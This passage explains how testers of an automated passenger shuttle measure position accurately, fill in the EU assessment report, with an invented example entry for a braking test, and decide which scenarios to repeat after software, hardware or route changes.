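Measuring position accurately matters as much as measuring time. The shuttle has 45 centimetres of room on each side of its lane, and an ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, so testers need a corrected receiver or an optical system accurate to a few centimetres. At 30 km/h the shuttle moves 83 centimetres between readings if the instrument takes ten per second, but only 8 centimetres if it takes 100.

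The pass criterion has to allow for the remaining measurement error. If the shuttle must stay at least 50 centimetres from the van and the position measurement is accurate to 5 centimetres, the measured distance should be at least 55 centimetres. A reading of 52 could mean that the shuttle came as close as 47.

The test equipment can also change the result. A network emulator adds a little delay even when set to zero, and a switch for disconnecting a sensor may disturb the sensor's signal. The EU regulation requires testers to document any modification of the ADS for a test, along with evidence of its effect. A few runs without the equipment usually provide enough evidence.

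### Filling in the report

The EU regulation contains a model for the technical service's assessment report. One part covers tests without a failure, and another covers tests with one. Each asks why the testers chose their scenarios, which is the natural place for the results of the STPA. The model then has six fields for every test. An invented entry for scenario 1 could read as follows:

| Field | Example entry |
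|---|---|
| Objectives | Check that a normal stop command works from 30 km/h with standing passengers |
| Test conditions | Dry track, full load, emulated network with 70 ms delay, versions of the shuttle and station software |
| Measured quantities and devices | Time (satellite clocks), position (corrected satellite receiver), acceleration (sensor at 100 readings per second, with the smoothing stated) |
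| Acceptability criteria | 2.4 m/s², 5 m/s³, braking within 0.5 s, stop within 21 m |
| Results | 12 valid runs; worst values 2.3 m/s², 4.6 m/s³, 0.41 s and 20.6 m |
| Comparison with the manufacturer's documentation | The manufacturer declares braking within 0.40 s; one run took 0.41 s |

Here the shuttle meets every limit in the programme but misses the manufacturer's own figure by a hundredth of a second. The regulation requires the results to match the manufacturer's description, so the authority can't ignore the difference. The manufacturer has to correct either the brakes or the description.

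The model has no obvious place for an override during a fault. This test fits best in the part on failures, with a cross-reference to the other part, which covers the same command without a fault. The model also has no field for invalid or abandoned runs, but testers can list them with the results. The regulation requires the report to record the test parameters well enough for someone else to repeat the setup. Testers should also attach the raw recordings, because a later team may want to calculate the jerk with different smoothing.

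The approval certificate includes a shorter results sheet, which lists the selected scenarios and overall results but has no fields for individual tests. A city that sees only the certificate's annexes may therefore not find out how quickly the shuttle stops, and would have to ask the manufacturer for the full report. Assessors outside the EU may also want to see the full report. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026.

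### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the software that the testers used. The EU regulation therefore requires an identification number for the ADS software relevant to the approval, and software updates must comply with UN Regulation No 156. When an update changes how the ADS works in a way that matters for the approval, the identification number must change too. Every entry in the vehicle's log must also show which software was running, so investigators can match a road incident to the right tests.

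It is less clear whether the number also covers the operator station. The manufacturer has to document off-board software and remote capabilities, but the regulation defines the number as identifying the software "of the ADS". Moving the "refused" message to another corner of the screen might therefore leave the number unchanged, even though operators could start to miss the message. A careful manufacturer would give the station its own version number and treat its updates in the same way.

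Repeating all ten scenarios after every update would be expensive, and under the regulation, authorities should avoid duplicate tests where possible when a manufacturer seeks a new approval to separate old software from new. To help decide which scenarios to repeat, testers mark the changed part on the control structure from the STPA and follow the commands and information that pass through it.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
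|---|---|
| Path planning in the ADS | Scenarios 3 to 7 and 9 in simulation or on the rig, then the worst cases on the track |
| Layout of the operator's screen | Scenario 10 with operators, and the refusal in scenario 4 |
| Brakes or tyres | Scenarios 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 on the track, and the comparison between simulation and track |
| Modem or mobile provider | New recordings on the route, then scenarios 2 and 7 |
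| A new street | Network recordings, and any scenario that the street makes harder |

Ciuffo and colleagues say that a new location requires an amended approval, possibly after further tests. If the new street has a tighter bend or a tram crossing, the manufacturer should also revisit the hazard list.

The table can miss side effects, because a change in one program sometimes slows down another that shares its computer. Testers should therefore run a short set of tests on the rig after every update, whatever has changed. They should compare the new measurements with the old ones as well as with the limits. If braking used to begin after 0.30 seconds and now begins after 0.38, the shuttle still passes, but a few more such updates would use up the margin.

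Experience on the road can also reveal gaps in the programme. Manufacturers must report every year on communication problems, if the safety concept depends on communication, and on contact with the remote operator during major failures. They must report within one month if a vehicle fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it needs to. Each such event should go back into the STPA, and the programme needs a new scenario if no existing one would have revealed the problem.

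A mobile provider can change the shuttle's connection by reconfiguring its masts, while the software number in the shuttle's log stays the same. The manufacturer can detect this only by continuing to measure delays and gaps in service and comparing them with the values used in the tests. If the shuttle passed with gaps of up to half a second and the route now has gaps of two seconds, the connection tests are out of date.
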